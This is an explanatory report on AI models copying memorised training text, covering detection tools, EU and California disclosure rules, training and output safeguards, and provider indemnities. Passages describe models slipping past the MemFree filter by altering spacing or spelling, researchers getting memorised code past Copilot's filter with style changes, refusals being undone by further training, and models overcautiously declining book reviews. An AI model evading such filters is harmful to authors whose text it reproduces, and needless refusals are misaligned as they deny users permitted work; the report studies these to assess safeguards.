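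The worked example of joint care used an assumed rate of one copied passage per 10,000 published answers, which happens to match the share of answers in which Aerni and colleagues found 1,000 or more copied characters. At that rate, and without a filter, a web search was worthwhile if the harm exceeded €60,000. If the rate were one in four million, as in OpenAI's count of news articles, the harm would have to exceed about €24 million. A company should therefore be much more willing to check a tutorial full of configuration code than a short story, since models copy most in tutorials.

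## Who can recognise a copy when the training data is undisclosed

A company that decides to check its tutorial needs text to compare it with. Aerni and colleagues claim only that undisclosed training data complicates detection for users and application developers, and their experiment shows that outsiders can find a good deal of copied text. They found the 1,024 copied characters in the Nginx tutorial without Anthropic's help. But they had a huge collection of web text and their own software for searching it, and the employee has neither. An ordinary user's ability to find copies depends mainly on which text the available tools search.

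### Web search and plagiarism checkers

The simplest check is a free web search for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks. DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content infringe pre-existing copyright works?* (2026) advises businesses to assess the risk of infringement before they use AI output, and for text this search is the obvious first step. Plagiarism checkers save time by comparing short pieces of a whole document with a web index, and often with journals or student essays too, but neither they nor search engines can search an undisclosed training set.

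Google's Gemini app has a "double-check response" feature, which highlights parts of an answer and shows similar results from Google Search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) points out that these results change in real time and so differ from the data Google trained Gemini on. It also notes that search engines may drop results for efficiency or profit.

Even if a search finds the employee's passage on a blog, the model may have learned it from another page with the same text, such as the software's official documentation. The blog post may be newer than the model, and the blogger may even have used the same model to generate it. The passage may also be so standard that several people wrote it independently.

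This uncertainty hardly matters to the company, because the match is already a good reason to rewrite the passage or ask permission. It matters more if the company wants to credit the author, since it may credit the wrong person, and most to an author who sues and has to prove copying. According to DLA Piper, courts may make the defendant prove that a work was not in the training data if the similarity is particularly high. French senators proposed a bill in December 2025 that would make courts presume that a work was used whenever there was a plausible sign of it, but they had not voted on it by April 2026.

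A passage may be a copy even if a web search for it finds nothing. The model may have memorised a page that has since been deleted, or text that was never on the open web, such as a licensed archive or a scanned book. A search for the exact sentence will also miss a copy if the model changed even one word. Finding nothing therefore makes copying less likely, but the user can't tell by how much.

### Notices in coding assistants and chatbots

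Programmers have a better tool for recognising copies. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, offers a coding assistant called Copilot. It compares each suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. According to GitHub's documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1 percent of suggestions. The user or their employer can have Copilot discard matching suggestions, or allow them and receive links to the matching files and the name of any licence Copilot finds.

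The index excludes private repositories and everything outside GitHub, so it would miss a configuration file that exists only on the tutorial author's website. GitHub refreshes it every few months, and code deleted before the latest refresh may be missing even if a model trained on it. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered. The employee in the tutorial case never sees these notices because they are using a writing app.

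General model services reveal less. Aerni and colleagues received a "RECITATION" error from Gemini 1.5 through its developer interface, so the firm behind the writing app would see such an error and could decide whether to tell the employee. When an OpenAI model stops mid-sentence, the user has to guess why. If there is neither an error nor a sudden stop, the user still learns little about whether the text is a copy, because these mechanisms miss some copies.

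The employee could also ask the chatbot where the passage came from. Without web search, the model would have to generate a source the way it generates any other text. Aerni and colleagues found that models correctly credited some of the quotations they reproduced, but gave the wrong source or none for others.

### Searching the real training data

For a few models, anyone can check an answer against the full training set. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models and built OLMoTrace to search it. For the institute's largest model at the time, OLMoTrace searched 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

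The tool is fast because the institute sorted the data in advance. Its index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a string, the software checks the middle of the list, works out which half the string belongs in, and repeats this on that half. Each lookup takes about 40 steps. The software runs a lookup from every token of the answer to find the longest stretches that appear word for word in the data. It then keeps the rarest stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten source documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

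Users can often follow a link from a matching document to the original web page. However, OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, and a match cannot continue past a full stop or line break. It would therefore split a copied configuration file into separate lines, many of them too common to pass its rarity filter.

A match in the training data does not prove that the model got the text there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. They had GPT-4o rate the top document in each list of matches, and it rated only 63 percent of these documents as relevant to the conversation. Some of the rest presumably shared a phrase with the answer by chance.

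Exact matching also fails when a model keeps the structure of a program but renames its variables to suit the user. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage search that can handle such changes. An encoder converts each piece of code into a list of numbers, with similar code getting similar numbers, and the software uses these to find the 100 snippets closest to the generated code. It then compares those snippets with the generated code in detail. On artificially renamed code, the system did about as well as an established plagiarism detector for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4 percent better for fragments of 60 or more. That test searched 100,000 snippets, whereas modern training sets contain billions. The method also needs access to the training data, so it can't help someone who uses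 a closed model.

### Statistical tests

Researchers who cannot see the training data sometimes use a *membership inference* test, which estimates whether a particular text was in it. The test often relies on the probability that the model assigns to the text. Training on a text raises that probability, so an unusually high value suggests that the text was in the training data.

Common phrases also get high probabilities, which makes the result hard to interpret. Aerni and colleagues compared the perplexity of 50-character strings, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The median was 282 for strings they found online and 370 for those they did not. The strings found online were generally more predictable, but the medians are close enough that many of the others were probably just as predictable.

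The test is nearly useless to the employee. The model generated the tutorial from probable tokens, so most of the text will have a high probability whether or not it is a copy. Testing the original page would make more sense, but the employee would first have to find it. The test is better suited to an author who has a page and wants to know whether a provider trained on it. Even then, a positive result would not show that any particular answer copied the page, and a chatbot's ordinary interface doesn't display the probabilities used in the test.

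### What providers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data they used for a given type of content, such as text. They must also list the top 10 percent of domain names, by amount of content, from the websites they crawled themselves. Small and medium-sized companies may instead list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For licensed data, providers need only state that they have licences and what types of content the licences cover.

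The template does not require providers to list individual works. It also lets them report the amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these ranges because the group had proposed precise figures.

Providers were slow to comply with the requirement to publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, scored highest. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

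By August, the Dublin research group that two of these researchers belong to had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the summaries an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It reports that no provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template calls for this information. The Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time that month. It demanded information about copyright compliance, among other things, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

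California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required a "high-level summary" of training datasets since January 1, 2026. It lists 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the dates of collection, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. OpenAI's, for example, groups its data into categories such as public material and data from partners, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

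California may not be able to require even this. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law as compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard the company's appeal on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28, so the duty to publish remained in force.

### Why a list of sources is not enough

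Suppose the employee wants to check one sentence from the tutorial: "Reload the server only after the test command finishes without warnings." The provider's summary names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows with each new crawl. The AI Accountability Lab found that most providers name Common Crawl without stating which version they used. If this provider also leaves out the version, the employee would have to search every one, and a single version can hold billions of pages.

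A complete list of domains would not solve this problem. Under the template, a provider that had crawled 10 million domains would name the million with the most text and leave out the other 9 million, which would probably include a small website about server software. Even if the author's site were listed, the employee could not tell from the sentence that it came from there, because the list would name domains without showing their text.

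The author's task is easier because they know their own domain and can look for it. The Commission's stated aim is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A full list would help many larger publishers do so, but it would do little to help anyone check an answer before publishing it.

Lists of training data can also be incomplete. In a copyright suit against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge thought Meta was unlikely to have used so few. If a court has trouble getting a full list from a company, someone reading a public summary is unlikely to notice what is missing.

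### A lookup service

A provider could keep its training data secret and still let users search it. The employee would submit the tutorial, and the provider would return any long matches with links to their sources. Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace could work for any model whose provider has the full training data. Finding no matches this way would be much stronger evidence than finding none on the web, because it would rule out long exact copies of anything in the training set.

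The European Commission's notice encourages providers to tell rightsholders, on request, whether they trained on protected content from a particular domain. This is voluntary. Because the requests are about domains, they could help the tutorial's author but not the employee.

Providers would probably object first that a lookup service gives away trade secrets. xAI has told the appeals court that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. A rival could submit millions of web pages to the service and map much of the training set. The provider could prevent most of this by accepting only passages that its own model had recently generated for that user. A rival could then check only text that the model had already revealed, one answer at a time. But authors could not use the service to search for their own pages, so they would still need the Commission's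 check by domain.

The same restriction helps with personal data. Liu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs can make personal information and copyrighted text in the training data easier to find. With an open search box, someone could type in a name and read the text around it. A service that accepts only the model's own answers and returns links instead of the surrounding text reveals much less. A link could still lead to a page about a private person, so the provider might have to withhold some results.

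Cost is a weaker objection. OLMoTrace runs on an ordinary cloud server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk storage, and needs no AI chips. At 4.46 seconds per answer, one machine could check about 19,000 answers a day if it handled them one after another. A chatbot with 500 million conversations a day would need about 26,000 machines to check one answer from each, but only 26 if users requested a check for one answer in 1,000. A provider with more training data would need more machines. But faster searches are possible, since GitHub allows Copilot's code matching 10 to 20 milliseconds to search an index of billions of files.

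A plagiarist could also misuse the service by changing a copied passage until the matches disappeared, but existing plagiarism checkers already make that possible. Providers may worry more that authors would use the results against them in court. That is an understandable reason for a company not to build the service, but a poor argument against requiring it, because the evidence would concern copies that the company's own model had made.

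### What a match cannot tell the provider

A provider with a perfect index would still not know whether the user may publish the passage. The company in the tutorial case might have written the matching page itself and forgotten about it, or bought a licence from the author. The provider could not distinguish either case from copying without permission.

Gurioli and colleagues make a similar distinction for code. Their system can find a likely source, but whether the reuse is plagiarism depends on attribution, licensing and context. Copilot's notices also name a licence, and many open-source licences allow copying if the user gives credit. The named licence still needs checking, because someone may have copied the code into their own repository and attached a licence they had no right to grant.

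Whether a use is lawful sometimes depends on the meaning of the text. EU law permits pastiche, which DLA Piper describes as a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with an earlier work. A parody of a famous poem may need to repeat several of its lines for readers to get the joke, but a concealed imitation that repeats the same lines might infringe. Software that counts matching characters would score both the same.

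This is another reason for the provider to warn users about a match instead of blocking it. A filter that blocked every match could stop authors from retrieving their own work, whereas a notice naming the page would let the company recognise its old tutorial at once.

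## Who can prevent copying, and how well each safeguard works

The company can learn from a notice that its tutorial contains someone else's text, but only after the model has copied it. Many safeguards act earlier, some before training starts. Only the provider can apply the earliest ones, which protect everyone who later uses the model, even people who never think about copying.

### Duplicates and data selection

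Models memorise repeated text most strongly, so providers remove duplicates before training. Their software finds long strings that occur more than once in the training data and keeps one copy of each. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes this as standard practice and adds that it seems to help models handle new text. The provider therefore loses little except computing time.

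In the best-known experiment, Lee and colleagues found that deleting exact duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates. Exact duplicates made up 6.7 percent of C4, a collection of web pages, and 18.6 percent of RealNews, a collection of news articles, probably because many newspapers print the same agency reports.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove. Suppose fifty sites have reposted the page behind the tutorial, each with its own server names scattered through the text. Software that looks for long exact matches could keep all fifty. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers put ten versions of an artificial passage into a model's training data and then ran a membership inference test. A score of 0.5 on this test means guessing, and 1 means perfect detection. Ten exact copies scored 0.90,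 and ten versions with four tokens changed scored 0.87. The score was still 0.68 with about a third of the tokens changed, compared with 0.59 for a single copy.

Some repetition in training data is deliberate. According to Google's report on its model *VaultGemma* (2025), the training mixture draws more heavily on some sources than others because their quality differs, so one document may be used up to seven times.

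A provider can also remove particular texts from the training data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tested this in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection. The researchers took 177 email addresses that models had memorised, deleted the training text that overlapped with them, and repeated the fine-tuning. The new models memorised only 10 of the addresses.

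This works well for text that someone has already identified, but nobody had identified the page behind the tutorial. *Apertus* left out every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies of those sites collected earlier. The tutorial's author could have kept the page out by blocking the crawlers, but reposts on other sites would have stayed in.

### Training with gaps or noise

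*Apertus* used Goldfish loss, a method that skips some tokens when training the model to predict text. A formula applied to the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to skip, so a passage has the same gaps each time it appears. A model reciting the passage has to guess at every gap. If there are ten gaps and it guesses right half the time, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is about one in a thousand.

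The method can fail when a text exists in several versions. Of the 10,672 book passages the team tested, the model reproduced 22 largely intact, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. The preceding 50 tokens determine where the gaps fall, so a different line break moves the gaps and lets the model learn from one version what it missed in another. Shakespeare's plays are out of copyright, but a model could memorize a widely reposted tutorial in the same way.

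Training with differential privacy limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each adjustment. This provides a mathematical guarantee, for two numbers ε and δ, that the probability of any outcome with the example in the training data is at most e^ε times its probability without it, plus δ.

Google trained VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, with ε = 2 and δ of about one in ten billion, counting each 1,024-token sequence as one example. If a model that had never seen a page had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it out, training on that page once could raise the chance to at most 7.5 in a billion, which is the original chance multiplied by e² (about 7.4), plus δ. Google tested the model on about a million training samples and found no memorisation, even counting continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 percent.

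But the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate example. If the page appears seven times, the factor becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million, and the upper limit rises to roughly one in 800. The true chance may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out copying, so a provider that uses differential privacy still needs to remove duplicates.

The bigger problem is that differential privacy lowers a model's quality. Google says that VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On a test of trivia questions it scored 11 percent, against 40 percent for a similar-sized Gemma model without the protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that the method also leads to more false statements. The researchers fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had software check what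 it then wrote about recent AI topics. Its claims were correct 37.7 percent of the time without differential privacy, 33.8 percent with ε = 16 and 31.6 percent with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 percent before fine-tuning, so at the strictest setting it seems to have learned nothing measurable about those topics.

These tradeoffs help show what "appropriate measures" could mean for a provider. Removing duplicates takes few resources and works well, so a provider that skipped it would struggle to claim it had been careful. A court could hardly expect a provider to train a general chatbot with differential privacy, because that would make the product much worse for users to prevent a fairly rare event.

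An application developer can use some of these methods if it fine-tunes a model on its own documents. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that duplication accounts for most of the memorisation in some fine-tuning collections, including one of company emails, so developers should remove duplicates too. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) tests a penalty applied during fine-tuning when the model becomes much more confident about a string of words than the original model was. But careful fine-tuning protects only the developer's documents, and the model may still retain whatever it had memorised before.

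### Removal after training

If the tutorial's author complains, the provider could delete the page from its data and train a new model. That is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model forget a text, usually called unlearning. OpenAI said in Munich that none of these methods works. A position paper by Thaker and colleagues, cited in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), argues that the field's benchmarks are weak measures of progress. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate memorised text during training, but the experiments used small models, with at most 1.7 billion weights.

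Even a perfect removal method would require the provider to know what to remove, so it would help after a complaint but would not have prevented the first copy. The provider can get much of the same benefit sooner by adding the passage to an output filter.

### Refusals

Providers also train models to decline some requests, such as one for the full text of a recent novel. This can prevent copying when the user names the work, but it does not protect the tutorial, because a request for help with server software gives the model no reason to refuse.

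Trained refusals also block some legitimate requests. Aerni and colleagues saw models decline to write a book review because of copyright concerns, although a review needs little or none of the book's text. Refusals also leave the memorised text in the weights, so a determined person may still be able to extract it. The *Apertus* report warns that anyone who has a model's weights can undo its guardrails with further training, so the team focused on filtering the data.

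### An instruction not to copy

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model not to copy, which an application developer can do in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Aerni and colleagues tested two system prompts on some of their writing tasks, including tutorials. One was an ordinary assistant prompt, adapted from Claude's, that didn't mention originality. The other told the model to write completely original text, so that an online search for a few words of it would find no match.

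The specific instruction cut the average overlap rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16 percent to about 6 percent. GPT and Claude models improved less, but by at least 3 percentage points. The ordinary assistant prompt helped a little on average but made no difference to matches longer than about 100 characters. The specific instruction reduced some of these longer matches, but models still occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters, or about 100 words.

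He, Hayase and colleagues gave models the openings of novels to continue. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), they report that a system prompt against copying hardly reduced it, and that one model copied slightly more with the prompt than without it. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the test is weak evidence about how well such a prompt works in finished chatbots.

The Aerni experiment suggests that users could easily meet a duty to ask for original text, but that the duty would do little to prevent the most serious copying. The instruction works best on short matches, many of which are stock phrases that no author would complain about. Suppose the employee left it out and the tutorial contained 650 copied characters. The author could say that the employee should have asked, but could not show that asking would have helped, since copies of that length also appeared with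 the instruction in place. An employee who did ask could not know whether it had worked.

The researchers also put the instruction in the system prompt, which the writing app's users cannot see or change. A user can type a similar instruction into a request, but the experiment did not test that. The application developer is better suited to this duty than users are, because it can write the instruction once for all its customers and measure the effect across thousands of answers.

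### How an output filter works

An output filter checks the model's text as the model writes it, or once the answer is complete. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes one called MemFree, which checks every token. MemFree first indexes the 10-token sequences that recur in the training data. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree looks up the sequence formed by that token and the nine before it. If the sequence is in the index, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to choose another.

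In a simplified example, the software blocks indexed sequences of five words, and the index covers the sentence "Reload the server only after the test command finishes without warnings." The model has written "Reload the server only" and generates "after" next. That would complete an indexed sequence, so the software rejects it and the model produces "when" instead. The model then continues freely as far as "the test command finishes", where "without" would complete another indexed sequence, so it produces "with no warnings".

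Storing every sequence as text would take a lot of space, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, which records the sequences without keeping their words. The filter starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. For each of the n sequences, k functions each pick a position, and the software sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a new sequence, the software checks the bits at the k positions the same functions pick for it. If any bit is 0, the sequence is definitely not in the index. If all are 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those bits.

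Mitzenmacher (2018), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures*, gives the usual estimate for the probability of such a false positive:

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With seven functions and 9.6 bits per sequence, kn/m is 7 ÷ 9.6, or about 0.73. About 52 percent of the bits are then 1, so the chance of a false alarm is 0.52 to the seventh power, or about one lookup in a hundred. At that rate, Ippolito and colleagues needed only 1.6 gigabytes for the Pile, the 800-gigabyte public collection used to train GPT-Neo. This is enough for about 1.3 billion sequences.

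Whether a 1 percent error rate is acceptable depends on what the filter does with a match. A 500-token answer needs about 500 lookups, so the filter will raise about five false alarms, each leading to one change of wording. If the filter instead discarded every answer with a match, it would discard more than 99 percent of original answers of that length. To reduce that share to 1 percent, the provider would need about 22.5 bits per sequence, or 3.8 gigabytes for the same index, which is still small.

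The provider could also ignore isolated matches, since a long copied passage would produce many in a row. *Data Portraits* (2023) tested a Bloom filter of the Pile on new text from the New York Times and found a false-positive rate of 0.07 percent, slightly below the filter's 0.1 percent design rate. All the false matches were isolated.

MemFree prevented almost all exact copying. A model with 6 billion weights completed more than 12,000 test passages from its training data word for word without MemFree, but only four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be in MemFree's index. Speed is not a problem, since one processor core handled 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

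Checking each token requires control over how the model generates text, which the provider has but the firm behind the writing app usually doesn't. The firm can check finished answers, but it has no training data to check them against. The provider could in principle give the firm a Bloom filter built from that data, since nobody can read the text out of the filter. But anyone with the filter could test whether a passage was in the data, so a provider that wants to keep its sources secret might refuse.

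### Near copies

In the five-word example, the filter worked as designed, but the output was still a copy. "Reload the server only when the test command finishes with no warnings" contains none of the indexed sequences, yet the person who wrote the original would recognise it at once. Ippolito and colleagues found the same problem in real models. When the filter blocked the exact wording, models often changed the spacing, swapped "and" for "&" or misspelled a word, then continued the memorised passage. Even without a filter, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted close copies as well as exact ones. They could also get memorised code past the filter that GitHub's Copilot used in 2022 by making ordinary style changes to their requests.

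Researchers have since tried methods that don't depend on matching strings. *SCOPE* (2025) describes one that works on the model's internal representation of meaning. *Anchored Decoding* combines the next-token probabilities of an ordinary large model, which may have memorised protected books, with those of a smaller "safe" model trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text. The result stays as close to the large model's probabilities as possible without exceeding a set distance from the safe model's. When the large model is reproducing a novel, it assigns a probability of nearly 1 to a word that is unlikely under the safe model, so the limit takes effect. Elsewhere the two models mostly agree, and the software saves the unused allowance for later tokens.

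He and colleagues tested the method on 16 novels still under copyright. They measured how much more the large model copied than the safe one, and asked which methods could remove at least 75 percent of that difference. Their method did so for all six pairs of models they tried, while MemFree did so for only one. In that pair, 53 percent of the statements in short biographies by the large model, Llama 3.1 70B, were correct with the new method, against 37 percent with MemFree. The new method made the model run about 10 percent slower than normal.

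Those are good results for novels, but the models were only continuing the openings of books. Nobody has shown how well the method works for ordinary requests. It also can't stop the safe model from copying what it has memorised. Much writing about server software carries an open licence, so the page behind the tutorial might be in the safe model's training data. Many open licences still require credit. The method needs the large model's token probabilities at every step, so it suits providers and people running open-weight models.

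### Blocking too much

A filter that checks for short sequences blocks much text that anyone should be free to write. Ippolito and colleagues looked up the reference answers from standard benchmarks in their index of 10-token sequences. For summaries of US bills, 88.6 percent contained at least one match. That figure overstates the problem, because the index returns a false match in 1 percent of lookups, so a long text will almost always trigger at least one. Of the individual sequences in those summaries, 3 percent matched, so about two-thirds of the matches were probably real. One was the name of a law, "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", which a summary can hardly reword.

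Short factual answers did worse. In two sets of questions, about 10 percent of the sequences matched, often because a name took up all ten tokens. In one set of Russian texts, 43 percent matched. The model's vocabulary was mainly English, so it split Russian words into many pieces and ten tokens covered very little text. A provider that tested its filter only in English would miss this problem.

Filters can also break code. Replacing a word in an explanation may make the sentence slightly awkward, but replacing one in a configuration file may prevent the server from starting. An instruction to write something nobody has written before could do similar damage, because tutorials contain many standard lines that have only one correct form.

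Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving some sources, such as legal documents, out of the index and matching longer sequences. Copilot's minimum match length of about 150 characters lets most standard lines through, but it also misses a distinctive sentence of 100 characters. No single length suits both poems and configuration files, which strengthens the case for warning users about matches in code instead of changing the code.

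### Checking before publication

The last safeguard is the company's own check, usually a web search, which needs no access to the model. A person who finds the original page can recognise a near copy that software would miss, but the page is harder to find when the wording has changed.

Near copies get past almost every safeguard, so a provider can't work out the combined effect of several safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. If removing duplicates stopped 90 percent of copies and a filter stopped 90 percent of the rest, only 1 percent would remain. But if the copies that survive the first step are mostly altered, the filter may catch very few of them. Adding a safeguard that works differently, such as *Anchored Decoding* or a human reader with the original page, may help more than adding another exact-match check.

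The table shows who can use each safeguard when the provider hosts the model.

| Safeguard | Provider | Application developer | End user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates, selecting data | Yes | Own fine-tuning data only | No | Near-duplicates |
| Goldfish loss | Yes | If it controls fine-tuning | No | Texts with several versions |
| Differential privacy | Yes | If it controls fine-tuning | No | Weaker model, more false statements |
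| Removal after training | Yes, but unreliable | No | No | Someone must identify the text first |
| Trained refusals | Yes | If it controls fine-tuning | No | Requests that name no work |
| Instruction not to copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the request | Long copies still appear |
| Output filter | Yes, using training data | Yes, using public text | No | Near copies, blocked standard text |
| Anchored Decoding | Yes | Rarely | No | Untested on ordinary requests |
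| Check before publication | No | Can build in a checker | Yes | Deleted pages, altered wording |

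## Application developers, contracts and open-weight models

The firm behind the writing app has more safeguards available than its customers but fewer than the provider. How many it has depends on whether it sends each request to a model on the provider's servers, adds its own documents to such a model, or downloads a model's weights and runs them itself. That choice also affects who pays if the model copies a passage.

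### Three ways to build a writing app

A firm that uses a hosted model benefits from any precautions the provider took during training and any output filter on the provider's servers. It may be able to turn some of this protection off. According to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, developers who use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can choose to block output that matches protected code or only mark it. The firm also decides what its users see, so if its app hides the provider's mark on a matching passage, they don't get the warning.

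A firm that adds its own documents to a model takes on part of the provider's role. If it fine-tunes the model on 20,000 tutorials written by its customers, the model may memorise one customer's tutorial and repeat it to another customer. The firm chose those documents and can search all of them, so it can't blame undisclosed data. If the model instead fetches documents for each question, the firm knows which ones it fetched and can link to them. But any web page the model memorised during the provider's training is still in the weights, and the firm still has no way to search for it.

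Downloaded weights include only the safeguards trained into the model, and a firm that downloads them can undo the model's refusals with further training. The provider can't filter the model's answers or see how often it copies training data. If the provider discovers that the model recites somebody's page, it can release a better version, but it can't make anyone install it.

| | Hosted model | Hosted model with the firm's own data | Downloaded weights |
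|---|---|---|---|
| The firm inherits | Training safeguards, refusals, the provider's filter | The same, for the provider's data | Training safeguards, refusals |
| It may be able to switch off | Adjustable filters | Adjustable filters | Refusals |
| It must supply | An instruction not to copy, tests, notices to users | Also the rights to its data, duplicate removal, links to fetched documents | Also an output filter and updates |

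### Who has to check the output

The main providers' business terms leave most of the checking to the customer, here the firm behind the writing app. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design and use of any application they build on its AI services. Google Cloud warns in its *Service terms* that a service may produce the same or similar output for several customers, and makes each customer solely responsible for how it uses the safety filters.

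Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to decide whether outputs suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing them. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. Because that warning is about false statements, the writing-app firm would have to tell the employee that the tutorial might be wrong, but not that somebody else might have written it.

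These clauses determine which of two companies is to blame, but they give the customer no new way to find copied content. Google's terms may even discourage one way of looking, because they forbid customers to extract components of its models and give "using prompts to discover training data" as an example. Testing an app with ordinary writing requests is probably safe, but feeding the model the openings of well-known pages to see whether it continues them is roughly what the clause describes, and Google may suspend a customer on suspicion alone. Microsoft, by contrast, makes testing for copied content a condition of its legal protection on Azure.

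### Who gets an indemnity

All four providers promise to defend certain business customers if someone claims that a model's output infringes their intellectual property. The promises differ most in how they treat filters and edited text.

| Provider | Who has the promise | If the customer bypasses filters | If the customer edits the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API customers; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | No cover, even for merely not using a relevant filter | No cover |
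| Microsoft | Customers of the products it lists as covered | No cover | Covered, unless the customer should know that the edited text is likely to infringe |
| Google Cloud | Paying customers of listed services | No cover, including for ignoring source citations | Covers unmodified output only |
| Anthropic | Paying business customers | No separate condition | No cover to the extent that the claim arises from the edit |

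None of the four covers a customer who knew, or should have known, that its use of the output would probably infringe, so careless customers are excluded as well as deliberate copiers. All four also exclude trademark claims. Google withdraws its cover if the customer keeps using a text after the rightsholder complains.

The rules on editing can penalise sensible behaviour. The employee with the server tutorial would naturally replace the example server names with the company's own, which doesn't make the page any more of a copy. Yet OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withhold the indemnity if the customer modified the output, even if the edit did not cause the infringement. A provider has good reason not to pay for a passage that the customer added, but Anthropic's narrower wording is enough to exclude such passages.

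People with individual accounts get much less protection. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, users must evaluate output before sharing it and accept that they use it at their "sole risk". OpenAI promises them no indemnity and limits its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. A business that uses such an account must indemnify OpenAI. The small company in the tutorial case might well have chosen ChatGPT Business, but the output indemnity doesn't appear to cover that plan either, because OpenAI's definition of "Enterprise" customers excludes it.

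The people without an indemnity are often those least able to check a text or pay for a mistake, though a provider can reasonably charge for taking on a legal risk. At a 2025 conference covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York Times lawyer Simone Procas predicted that the public would dislike being blamed through terms of use, since people can easily copy without meaning to. Van Lindberg, a technology lawyer on the same panel, thought whoever elicits a particular response should be responsible for it. But Lindberg was discussing deliberate prompting, and "sole risk" also covers an employee who asked for an ordinary tutorial.

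### Microsoft's list for developers

Microsoft comes closest to specifying what an application developer should do. To keep Microsoft's protection on Azure, the firm behind a writing assistant must include a standing instruction against copyright infringement. It must test the app for copied third-party content, deal with any significant continuing problem, and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone makes a claim. It must also set the protected-text filter to block matches and run another filter against attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

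For code, however, the developer may choose to have matches marked instead of blocked, provided that it complies with any licence cited in the notice. This suits configuration files, which a blocking filter could easily break. The writing-app firm would need both settings because a server tutorial mixes explanation and code.

Some apps show text to the user while the filter is still checking it, which makes the app faster but gives the customer less coverage from Microsoft. Microsoft doesn't cover text that the filter later marks as protected, and it covers code marked this way only if the customer complies with the cited licence.

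This arrangement resembles the rule that produced the lowest total cost in the textbook example of joint care. Microsoft pays if a passage gets through while the filter is on, which gives it a reason to improve the filter, and the firm pays if it turned the filter off. The required instruction is probably the least useful item on the list, since models in the Aerni experiment still copied long passages when told to be original. The tests should help more, because a developer can use them to find which of its features copy most.

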